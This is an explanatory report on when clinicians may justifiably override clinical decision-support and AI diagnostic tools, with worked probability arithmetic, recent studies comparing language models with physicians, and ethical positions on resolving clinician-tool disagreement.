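# When clinicians may justifiably override clinical decision-support tools

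## What decision-support tools recommend and what an override is

A clinical decision-support tool is software, or a scoring rule, that gives a clinician an alert, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. Examples include a pop-up warning about two drugs that interact, a points score that a doctor adds up at the bedside, and an AI system that proposes a cancer treatment. Any of them can be wrong for a particular patient. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or modify what the tool recommends. Overrides are routine. Dean Sittig, a professor of biomedical informatics in Houston, puts the rate for most decision support above 90% in Kusterbeck's *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (2023), an article for emergency physicians. A rate that high could mean that the tools are poor or that clinicians are careless.

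### From drug alerts to language models

The simplest decision-support tool is the rule-based drug alert. A pharmacist or programmer writes a rule, such as "warn if the doctor orders drug B for a patient taking drug A", and the record system checks each new order against it. Many of these warnings are interruptive alerts, which stop the clinician's work until someone responds. A hard stop is stricter, because the clinician alone cannot dismiss it. Such rules are easy to read but also easy to get wrong. In Kusterbeck's article, Sittig gives the example of a patient who takes one drug by mouth and is prescribed another to put on the skin. The rule doesn't include the route, so the alert fires even though the drugs would interact only if the patient swallowed both.

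Doctors can work out bedside risk scores without a computer. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A higher total means a higher risk of death, and doctors use it to help decide who needs a hospital bed. The score does not include blood oxygen, so a 40-year-old with dangerously low oxygen can score zero.

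Imaging classifiers take a scan and return a category. One of them, EGP, uses no hand-written rules to read stress echocardiograms (ultrasound films of the heart under exertion) for signs of coronary artery disease. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes conventional tools, which match a patient's characteristics to an existing body of knowledge, from AI-based tools, which apply a model that developers trained on data from earlier patients. A clinician who doubts a drug alert can in principle look up the rule behind it, but a trained classifier may have no rule to look up.

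Treatment recommenders go beyond diagnosis and propose a treatment. In oncology, they produce a plan that doctors can compare with the one from the hospital's tumour board, the meeting of specialists who agree on a patient's care. The review *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* found that such systems often recommend treatment that fits the guideline perfectly but ignores a contraindication in the individual patient.

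Large language models are the newest decision-support tools. A clinician types or dictates a description of the case, and the model returns a list of possible diagnoses or a plan in fluent prose. The fluency is itself a hazard. In the blog post *The Medical AI Safety Checklist Clinicians Need*, Caplan, a physician, warns that neither confidence nor an accompanying explanation proves a recommendation reliable.

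### Accepting, modifying, rejecting

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as reviewers who "accept, reject, or revise" what an AI system produces. For example, a tool might flag a patient as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommend antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid. A doctor who orders both accepts the recommendation. A doctor who orders the antibiotics but reduces the fluid because the patient has heart failure revises it. A doctor who concludes that the patient has no infection and orders neither rejects it. In this report, revising and rejecting a recommendation both count as overrides.

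Other definitions are narrower. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, a bill two senators introduced in October 2025, defines an override as a decision "contrary to" the output, so it is unclear whether the doctor who halved the fluid overrode the tool. There is a similar gap in *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard from the health-data standards body HL7 that governs how a record system requests advice from an outside tool and displays it as a "card". The feedback sent to the tool can mark a card as accepted or overridden, but not as accepted with changes. A clinician who dismisses a card may select or type a reason, but the standard does not require one. If the clinician ignores the card, the tool receives no feedback. Override counts from systems like this will therefore miss some of what clinicians did.

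Clinicians also often look for more information before they accept, modify or reject a recommendation. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* surveyed cardiologists about cases in which the AI contradicted their own judgment on whether a patient had coronary disease. Their most frequent answer was to order more investigations. Many would seek a colleague's opinion or review the patient's records, and only a few would take no further action. These answers show what cardiologists expect to do, but they suggest that accept, modify and reject describe the final decision, which often follows a period in which the clinician has done none of the three.

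Some departures from a tool are fault reports rather than disagreements, as when a clinician discards another patient's result that the software has attached to the chart. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines*, a technical design for connecting AI to health records, says that a wrong-patient match needs correction and an incident report, while a clinician who sees the intended result and reasonably acts otherwise is exercising judgment.

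### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that a sepsis tool screens 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. It flags 40 of those 50, and also flags 95 of the 950 who don't have it. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | flagged patients with the condition ÷ all patients with it | 40/50 = 80% |
| Specificity | unflagged patients without the condition ÷ all patients without it | 855/950 = 90% |
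| Positive predictive value | flagged patients with the condition ÷ all flagged patients | 40/135 ≈ 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) | 0.80/0.10 = 8 |

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a tool performs on patients whose condition is already known. A clinician at the bedside sees a flag without knowing whether the patient has the condition, so the relevant figure is the positive predictive value. In this example, seven in ten flags are false alarms, even though the tool sounds accurate. The positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. On a ward where only 1 patient in 100 has sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 7%.

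The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a finding or test result multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition. Before the flag, the odds were 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it raises the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of 8/27, or about 30% again. A physical examination finding also has a likelihood ratio, so a clinician can in principle put the tool's output and the examination on the same scale.

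Calibration applies to tools that give a number instead of a flag. A tool is well calibrated if about 30 in 100 of the patients to whom it assigns a 30% risk turn out to have the condition, and likewise at every other level of risk: $P(\text{condition} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$. Calibration is separate from the ability to sort high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Halving every risk reported by a well-calibrated tool would leave the ranking of patients unchanged but make the risks too low.

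### The treatment threshold

A probability doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease, and B the benefit of treating one who does, both on the same scale. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average benefit of pB and an average harm of (1 − p)H. Treating does more good than harm when pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which happens when p is above

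$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + B}$$

This is the treatment threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so the flagged patient at 30% should get treatment. Suppose the doctor then examines this patient and makes a reassuring finding that has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and adds information the tool had not already counted. The odds fall from 8/19 to about 0.084, a probability of just under 8%, which is below the threshold and gives the doctor a case for overriding. If the benefit were nineteen times the harm, the threshold would be 5%, and the same finding would not be enough.

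A clinician may disagree with a tool about the probability, or may accept the probability but think the threshold should be different for this patient, for example because poor kidney function makes the drug unusually risky. Any tool that turns a risk into an alert has a threshold, whether or not its designers worked one out. Sittig says most alerts lean towards sensitivity because nobody wants to miss anything, which amounts to setting the threshold low for everyone.

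The formula simplifies the decision by allowing only two choices, treating and not treating. For a patient close to the treatment threshold, a further test is often better, and the cardiologists who said they would order more investigations were choosing that option. H and B are also rarely known precisely, partly because they depend on what the patient cares about.

### Right, wrong and justified

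If a clinician forms a view on a yes-or-no decision before seeing the tool's output, there are four combinations of the clinician and the tool being right or wrong. The counts below again assume, only for the arithmetic, that the tool is right in 90 cases out of 100, the clinician is right in 80, and their errors are independent.

| Tool | Clinician | Cases in 100 | Effect of an override |
|---|---|---|---|
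| Right | Right | 72 | None called for: the two agree |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | Replaces a right answer with a wrong one |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Saves the patient from the tool's error |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Nothing prompts one: the two agree |

The clinician and the tool disagree in 26 cases. The tool is right in 18 of them and the clinician in the other 8. A clinician who overrides at every disagreement gets 80 right answers, while one who always defers gets 90. A clinician who overrode only in the 8 cases where the tool was wrong would get 98. Selective overriding can therefore add up to 8 right answers over always deferring, but only if the clinician has some way to tell the cases apart. Disagreement alone can't distinguish them, because the clinician disagrees with the tool in all 26.

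The third row is also where automation bias does its damage. That is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and it turns a clinician's right answer into a wrong one. Average figures hide all of this. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, complain that evaluations of AI decision support often fail to capture when it is useful to clinicians and when it isn't. In the fourth row, agreement offers false comfort. (With more than two options, the tool and the clinician can also disagree and both be wrong.)

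Because nobody at the bedside can see which row they are in, an override counts as justified if the reasons available at the time support it, whether or not it turns out well. In the sepsis example, the doctor withheld treatment at a probability of just under 8%. If the numbers were sound, that was the right decision, even though about 8 in every 100 such patients will have sepsis. For those 8, the override was justified but wrong. An override can also turn out well without being justified, as when a doctor dismisses an interaction alert without reading it and the patient happens to come to no harm.

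Sittig makes much the same distinction about records. A tool's advice may look plainly correct afterward when it did not at the time, and a note showing that the clinician saw and considered the recommendation makes any mistake "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness". A written reason may still be a bad one, however. Justification as defined here depends on whether the facts within reach supported the override, including facts that a quick check would have found.

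### Five override triggers

The distinction Amann and colleagues draw between random and systematic errors in AI tools could help a clinician tell the 8 cases from the 18. Random errors come from noise and recording mistakes in medical data, and developers cannot remove them all. Systematic errors come from bias, for example when the training data do not represent the patients clinicians later use the tool on. Most random errors come without warning, although a clinician may notice a wrong weight in the chart. Systematic errors are easier to anticipate because they tend to recur in the same kinds of patient.

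An override trigger is a named circumstance that gives a clinician reason to consider an override. Five of them recur in guidance and research:

1. The clinician's examination of the patient contradicts the tool's output.
2. The patient differs in some relevant way from the people on whose data the developers built the tool.
3. Following the tool would delay treatment that the patient urgently needs.
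4. The tool is working from wrong, outdated or missing data about the patient.
5. The tool's recommendation departs from an accepted guideline and comes with no reason for the departure.

A trigger is a reason for the clinician to stop and consider, but the override may still be unjustified.

Each of these has some support in the literature, but in separate sources. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* covers conflict between a clinician's own judgment and the tool's output. On the second, *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that people left out of the training data "simply do not exist for the AI". Time pressure comes up in US device regulation. The Food and Drug Administration holds that software for time-critical decisions might not let a clinician independently review the basis for its advice, according to the law firm Covington's summary,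 *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). HL7 lists decisions based on outdated patient data among the safety risks of its own standard. As for guidelines, clinicians in the study *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted AI to confirm guideline-driven decisions rather than offer anything new.

No official standard appears to adopt the five as a set. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a 2024 report for AHRQ, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues wrote that no standard or widely adopted classification of override reasons existed, and proposed one with six domains. HL7 leaves the list of reasons to whoever builds the system. The Right to Override Act would require employers to train staff on when an override is appropriate, but doesn't define when that is. The California Legislature's bill *AB 2575*, in its June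 2026 version, also leaves the matter to professional judgment. The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* has five domains, but they are for assessing a tool before adoption. The closest informal match may be Caplan's checklist, which has clinicians judge an output against its intended use, inputs, population, evidence and consequences.

The five triggers are best treated as a working grouping, and they are incomplete. Boxwala and colleagues give one domain to patients' preferences and values and another to cost and feasibility, but none of the triggers covers either. A patient who refuses a transfusion on religious grounds gives the doctor a good reason to override a tool that recommends one, even if the tool's prediction is accurate, its data are complete and its advice follows the guideline.

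## Four views on who should prevail when clinician and tool disagree

Even when a trigger is present, someone has to settle the disagreement. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) found three answers in the ethics literature: the clinician should defer to the tool, the clinician should be free to overrule it, or a second clinician should decide. They think each is too blunt as a general rule. They propose working out what the disagreement is about before trying to resolve it.

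### Deferring to the tool by default

The case for deferring to the tool is older than medical AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by judgment with predictions from formulas fitted to earlier cases. He found about twenty studies that had tried both methods, on questions such as who would pass a training course or violate parole. The clinicians did clearly better in almost none of them.

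William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than the clinicians. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Experience didn't close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

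Meehl allowed for exceptions, and his example still frames the debate. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, nobody would stick to that figure after learning that he had just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not contain one. This example is easy because anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg will almost certainly keep the professor at home. A doctor's sense that a patient "doesn't look right" may be neither as easy to check nor as decisive. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so introduce more errors than they correct.

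Bjerring and Busch (2021), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, argue from this record that doctors have a duty to defer to more accurate AI systems. Their argument is roughly that a doctor ought to follow the best evidence within reach, and a more accurate system's output is better evidence than the doctor's own opinion. A doctor who meets this obligation therefore "will align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". This conclusion troubles Bjerring and Busch because they expect it to violate central tenets of patient-centred medicine. They also accept that a doctor's hard-to-articulate know-how may sometimes excuse a departure, though the burden of proof is then on the doctor.

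Grote and Berens (2020) give a milder version. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The algorithm has probably learned from several experts' opinions, and its developers have probably tested it against those experts, so deferring to it looks reasonable because it in effect favors the judgment of many doctors over that of one. The argument is weaker if those experts tended to make the same mistakes, because the algorithm would have learned them too. Grote and Berens also concede that the dermatologist can't easily decide how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm reached it.

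### What the 2026 comparisons measured

Recent studies give the deference view stronger evidence than Meehl had, at least for diagnosis. In the most elaborate, *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, 2026), Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA, a language-model system that works through a case step by step inside a simulated hospital record. The cases came from real patients at a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital, who divided the same cases among themselves, correctly diagnosed 78.1%. A second group of six doctors, four of them still in training, correctly diagnosed 71.1%.

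MIRA and the board-certified physicians had access to the same information. They questioned a chatbot that played the patient using only the written history, and they ordered tests from the same menu. If they requested a physical examination, they received the findings a doctor had recorded at the time. MIRA requested an examination in 97.1% of cases and the physicians in 87.8%. MIRA also ordered 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the physicians. Some of MIRA's lead may therefore come from gathering more of the available information, which is a real advantage but is different from reasoning better about the same facts.

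Nobody in the study saw or touched a patient. MIRA's examination findings came from a human examiner, and the history came from a discharge summary, which a doctor writes after the diagnosis is known. Ferber and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the chatbot playing the patient gave the diagnosis away, though they accept that its answers may be tidier than those of a real emergency patient. They also excluded people whose emergency department diagnosis did not match the final one. The doctors who originally treated these patients were therefore on the right track from the start, so the study can't show how MIRA would do where such doctors go wrong. The study may also understate what newer models can do. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, and The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* points out that these models were already outdated when the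 paper appeared.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians on emergency cases from a Boston hospital. *Science* published a revised version of the preprint in April 2026. The model and the physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, and two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them. In the published version, according to the medical reference service epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians. The gap narrowed as more information became available. In the preprint, which had 79 cases, the figures at admission were 79.7% for the model and 75.9% and 68.4% for the physicians.

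KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) explains that the model had only the health record text available at each point. The physicians were giving second opinions, not treating the patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, but the study did not test real-time decisions or the management of patients. Adam Rodman, a co-author of the study, told KIOS that the model would probably have been less impressive with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

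Another result in the preprint is harder for doctors to dismiss. On six diagnostic cases from an earlier study, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, barely above the 74% of physicians who could not. Six cases are very few, but physicians mostly failing to benefit from a more accurate tool is the pattern that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described.

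The widest gap comes from Microsoft, whose system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. The comparison was a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), and it tested generalists on complex cases that they might refer to a specialist in practice. Scoring can also overstate a model's advantage. In the Kenyan study *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, language models outscored clinicians on written cases, but their answers were much longer and so had more room to include the diagnoses and safety points that earned marks.

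The head of one medical AI start-up thinks it borders on "malpractice" for doctors not to consult the best models for a second opinion, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Consulting a model is a weaker demand than deferring to it, however. The main argument against deference is that a clinician at the bedside may disagree with the tool because of information it lacks. The two *Nature* and *Science* studies compared people and software that worked from written information, so they support trusting the tool's reasoning about the record but don't establish that a doctor should ignore something just noticed outside it. Grove's finding about interviews limits this argument, since extra information doesn't help a clinician who weighs it badly.

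Diagnosis is also the easier case for deference, because later events often reveal whether the clinician or the tool was right. A treatment decision may have several defensible answers, and a better diagnosis does not always improve the patient's health. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in India, writes in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that AI improved diagnoses in a 2026 Kenyan trial but did not significantly reduce treatment failure.

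### Leaving the decision to the clinician

The strongest argument for giving the clinician the last word is that whoever has to give the reasons for a decision should also have the power to make it. A patient who bleeds after taking a drug can ask the doctor why she prescribed it, and "the software recommended it" is a poor answer if she can't explain what the recommendation was based on. This argument doesn't depend on clinicians being more accurate than the tool.

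Official guidance mostly supports letting clinicians override the tool. Pozzi and colleagues quote the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They also quote World Health Organization guidance that clinicians should be able to override AI decisions. In the United States, the proposed Right to Override Act has a similar aim.

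The second argument is that much of what a clinician knows never enters the record. In TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical*, Thomas Buckley, joint first author of the *Science* study, says that a doctor may need to examine a patient before deciding, and that AI is still very far from reproducing all of a physician's reasoning. David Liebovitz of Northwestern University adds there that AI cannot yet gather and assess certain cues in tone of voice or body language. He also worries that doctors who rely on AI too heavily will lose skill. If that happens, a policy of deferring to the tool would gradually leave fewer clinicians able to spot a broken-leg case.

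Nurses' unions make both arguments and add a complaint about workplace power. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, opposes employers' use of AI to replace or override a nurse's professional judgment. Lisa Bannon's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 article in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a case that illustrates the unions' concern. An alert flagged a cancer patient in California for sepsis. The nurse, Melissa Beebe, was sure the alert was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count as an infection can. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she said she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood that the protocol required. Although one anecdote can't show how often nurses are right about such alerts, this one shows that a formal power to override may be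 of little use to someone who needs permission to use it and bears the blame alone.

The main reply is that a right to override does not help clinicians decide when to use it. Pozzi and colleagues cite guidance under which humans should overrule AI predictions "when necessary", without specifying when that is. A clinician who simply dislikes algorithms can discard good advice and still comply with such a rule. Their example of the harm is the 2015 crash of the Smiler rollercoaster in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that research has largely neglected the medical equivalent, in which a clinician wrongly overrules a correct AI and the patient suffers. The example therefore shows that the danger exists, but not how common it is on a ward.

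Much of the disagreement between these two camps is only apparent, because they address different questions. Bjerring and Busch ask what a doctor should believe, while the AI Act concerns what a person must be able to do. A doctor can therefore have the final say and still be wise to overrule the tool only rarely.

### Asking a second clinician

Kempt and Nagel (2022) instead propose a procedure, the "rule of disagreement". As Pozzi and colleagues report it, when an AI diagnosis contradicts the physician in charge, that physician must get a second opinion from another physician. This is because, in Kempt and Nagel's view, two doctors can explain themselves to each other, change their minds and share responsibility for the result, but a doctor can do none of this on equal terms with an AI system.

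The rule has more merit than its critics allow. In the earlier example of 100 invented cases, the tool and the first doctor disagree on 26. Suppose a second doctor decides those 26 and, like the first, is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the other two. The second doctor gets about 21 of them right. Adding the 72 cases in which the tool and the first doctor were both right brings the total to about 93, compared with 90 for always deferring to the tool. The rule does better because it amounts to a majority vote among the tool and the two doctors.

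That total depends mostly on the second doctor judging independently of the first, though. The second doctor has to be right in more than 18 of the 26 disputed cases, about 69%, to improve on deferring to the tool. Two doctors from the same department may share the same training and be misled by the same symptom. If the second always sides with the first, the total drops to 80. A colleague who hears the first doctor's opinion before forming one is presumably more likely to side with it.

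Pozzi and colleagues also object that finding a second doctor takes time that an emergency may not allow, and that this doctor may propose a third treatment rather than settle the disagreement. They add that the rule requires scrutiny only when the tool and the doctor differ, so it never catches cases in which they agree and are both wrong. This last gap matters because a tool that confirms a doctor's mistake will make the doctor harder to correct, and many prospective users want the tool for confirmation. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch cardiologists and 20 patients about a tool for ruling out coronary disease. Eight of the cardiologists and 12 of the patients named clarifying or verifying the physician's analysis as a benefit.

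### Sorting the disagreement first

Pozzi and colleagues use an invented case to show why they prefer to ask what a disagreement is about. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has previously bled from the gut. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism in one of the lung's minor arteries.

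Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. The standard treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that keeps clots from growing but makes bleeding more likely. The patient in this case has a small clot, for which the evidence on treatment is mixed and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The hospital's tool, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of anticoagulant. It has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about bleeding after bad experiences with anticoagulants.

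This patient would get the full dose if the doctor must defer to PE-TER, and monitoring if the doctor prevails. A second physician might choose either, or suggest a clot-dissolving drug. None of these rules takes into account why PE-TER's recommendation differs from Dr Parker's. Their scan readings and diagnoses match, so better diagnostic accuracy on either side would not resolve the disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues identify three other possible sources: the recommendations may rest on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or different values.

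Some arithmetic shows why the source matters. Let *c* be the reduction in the chance of a further serious clot that treatment brings, *b* the increase in the chance of a major bleed, and *w* how much worse the patient considers a bleed than a clot. Treatment is worthwhile when

$$c > w \times b$$

Suppose treatment lowers the risk of a clot by 3 percentage points (the figures here are invented). Each row below leads to the same disagreement over whether to give the full dose or monitor the patient.

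| Source of the disagreement | PE-TER's sum | Dr Parker's sum | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-TER lacks the bleeding history | 3 > 1 × 2, so treat | 3 < 1 × 5, so monitor | Enter the history and run the tool again |
| Both have the history but differ on how much it raises the risk | 3 > 1 × 2, so treat | 3 < 1 × 4, so monitor | Look for outcomes in similar patients |
| Both accept the same risks, but the patient dreads a bleed | 3 > 1 × 2, so treat | 3 < 2 × 2, so monitor | Discuss the choice with the patient |

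In the first row, Dr Parker has found something close to a broken-leg case. In the second, she disagrees with a tool whose record is as good as hers, and her confidence alone doesn't justify an override. In the third, the tool may have made no error, and the patient's wishes justify the override.

The published case describes PE-TER as comparing the patient with other stable and "overall healthy" people who did best on a full dose. But a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding is not overall healthy, a mismatch the case doesn't pursue. If the tool made that comparison, it either lacked the history or matched the patient to the wrong group, and Dr Parker has a much better reason to depart from it than a general preference for caution. Sorting the disagreement would reveal this, which is a point in the method's favour.

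Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of anticoagulant. They don't count this as overruling PE-TER, because she has taken its advice into account. It is still an override in the sense that covers modified recommendations, and it needs its own justification. A compromise can be worse than either original plan, for example if the short course brings most of the bleeding risk and little of the protection.

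The approach's weakness is that it gives doctors no procedure. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements would be undesirable, since the sources vary too much and both sides may be wrong. That is fair, but it leaves a doctor on a night shift with a set of questions, some of which she can't answer. If the tool doesn't show which facts it used, she can't tell the first row of the table from the second. Their objection that a second opinion takes too long also applies to sorting disagreements by type. The objection is less persuasive in their own example, where the patient is stable and the doctor plans to wait and watch, so there is probably time to phone a colleague.

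### The busy clinician as a safeguard

A more basic objection applies to every arrangement that depends on the clinician to notice the tool's errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, BMJ Future Health, May 2026) starts with a routine thyroid scan. The specialist judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and, if the tool is right, facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

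Following the tool is quick and easy to defend, and the patient bears most of the harm if it is wrong. Overriding it takes work and exposes the clinician to blame, so even a doctor who is confident that a cyst is benign has reason to order the biopsy the tool recommends. A hospital that relies on overrides to filter out false alarms should expect fewer overrides than the evidence warrants in cases like this. Pop-up warnings that clinicians can dismiss with a click, however, create the opposite incentive.

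Toro-Tobon argues that regulators have borrowed the idea of a "clinician in the loop" from engineering and built it on the fragile assumption that people already at the limit of their time and attention can also detect the errors of complex and opaque systems. The arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Experiments that give physicians deliberately wrong advice test the assumption directly. The argument is strongest against treating the clinician as the only safeguard. It follows that developers and hospitals should catch as many errors as they can before the output reaches a clinician, but not that clinicians should lose the power to override, since somebody must still decide what to do about the nodule.

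### Where the override triggers fit

Named triggers combine parts of the first two positions. Under this view, clinicians follow a well-tested tool by default when nothing distinguishes the case, as Meehl's evidence supports, but may depart from it when a trigger applies. Each trigger is a proposed kind of broken leg, and it remains to be judged whether it is a good reason to override the tool.

The 100 invented cases show how good it has to be. Of the 26 disagreements, the doctor is right in 8 and the tool in 18. Let *x* be the share of the 8 in which the trigger is present, and *y* its share of the 18. A doctor who overrides only when the trigger is present rescues 8*x* patients from the tool's errors and spoils 18*y* correct recommendations. Compared with always deferring, she comes out ahead when

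$$8x > 18y, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{x}{y} > 2.25$$

The ratio *x*/*y* is the trigger's likelihood ratio for an error by the tool. If a trigger is present in 6 of the 8 cases and 3 of the 18, overriding on it raises the total from 90 right answers to 93. A looser trigger that turns up in 7 of the 8 and 12 of the 18 lowers it to 85, even though it catches more of the tool's mistakes. The bar also rises as tools improve. With a tool that is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the same doctor, the ratio must exceed 4.75. (All this treats every error as equally harmful. If a missed cancer is far worse than a needless biopsy, the bar is higher for dismissing a cancer warning and lower for acting on a suspicion that the tool doesn't share.)

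Someone who would defer to the tool and someone who would let the clinician decide can therefore argue about each trigger separately, and they disagree for a different reason each time.

1. When the examination contradicts the tool, the crux is whether the finding adds reliable information that the tool did not already have. A doctor may have felt or seen something that no record contains. But MIRA used recorded examination findings too, and Grove's result on interviews suggests that clinicians can be misled by what they gather in person.

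2. When the patient differs from those the developers learned from, the crux is whether the difference changes the tool's accuracy. Every patient is unusual in some respect. The clinician's own experience may also include few people like this one, in which case the tool's weakness does not make the clinician's judgment any stronger.

3. When following the tool would delay urgent treatment, the crux is whether waiting would do more harm than acting without the tool's advice. Urgency by itself doesn't favour the clinician's diagnosis. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the model's lead was greatest at triage, when time and information were shortest. What urgency can favour is starting a treatment before the answer arrives.

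4. When the tool has wrong or missing data, the crux is whether the error would change the recommendation. This trigger is the closest to Meehl's original, because a clinician can often check the fact and a supporter of deference has no reason to defend an output that rests on a false one. The remaining dispute is whether to override or to correct the data and run the tool again.

5. When the tool departs from a guideline and gives no reason, the crux is whether the missing reason is evidence of a mistake. A supporter of deference will say that accuracy doesn't depend on explanation, and that the tool may have found a pattern that the guideline misses. The other side will answer that a doctor can't justify to a patient a departure that nobody can explain. Either way the doctor should check the guideline itself, since the prescriptions that Ferber and colleagues assessed followed guidelines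 more often when they came from MIRA than when they came from physicians.

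## When the bedside examination contradicts the tool

A doctor who examines a patient may find something that doesn't fit the tool's output, such as crackles in the lungs or a tender abdomen. These findings are seldom as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example, so the doctor has to weigh them against the output without double-counting information the tool has already used.

### Multiplying the odds

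Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia. A tool that uses vital signs and blood tests returns a negative result, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The doctor then listens to the patient's chest and hears fine crackles, which are short popping sounds, at the base of one lung. Say that these crackles have a likelihood ratio of 6, and that antibiotics do more good than harm above a probability of 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

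As before, the calculation runs in odds, so the 20% becomes 20 to 80.

| Stage | Calculation | Odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either result | 20/80 | 0.25 | 20% |
| After the negative tool result | 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.05 | about 5% |
| After the crackles | 0.05 × 6 | 0.30 | about 23% |

Based on the tool's result alone, the patient should not receive antibiotics. But the crackles raise the probability well above the threshold, which gives the doctor a case for overriding the tool.

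This works only if the crackles are new information. The ratio that belongs in the last row is

$$\text{LR}(\text{finding} \mid \text{tool}) = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{disease, tool result})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no disease, tool result})}$$

This likelihood ratio is how much more common crackles are in people with pneumonia than in people without it, among patients who all had the same result from the tool. A textbook likelihood ratio usually compares patients in general, and can be very different. If a nurse had already entered the crackles and the tool had weighed them correctly, the ratio would be about 1 and the probability would stay near 5%. The tool's result would have been negative even with the crackles included, so a doctor who multiplied the odds by 6 would be counting them twice.

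Partial overlap is probably more common. The tool in this example doesn't include crackles, but it does use temperature and blood oxygen, and a patient whose pneumonia causes crackles will often have a fever and low oxygen as well. If the crackles still have a ratio of 2 once the tool's result is known, the probability rises only to about 9%, just short of the threshold for treatment, which requires a ratio of at least 2.2. The doctor can't calculate the true ratio at the bedside, but judging whether crackles are still more than twice as common in the patients with pneumonia is easier than judging whether to trust the tool.

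### How clinicians double-count

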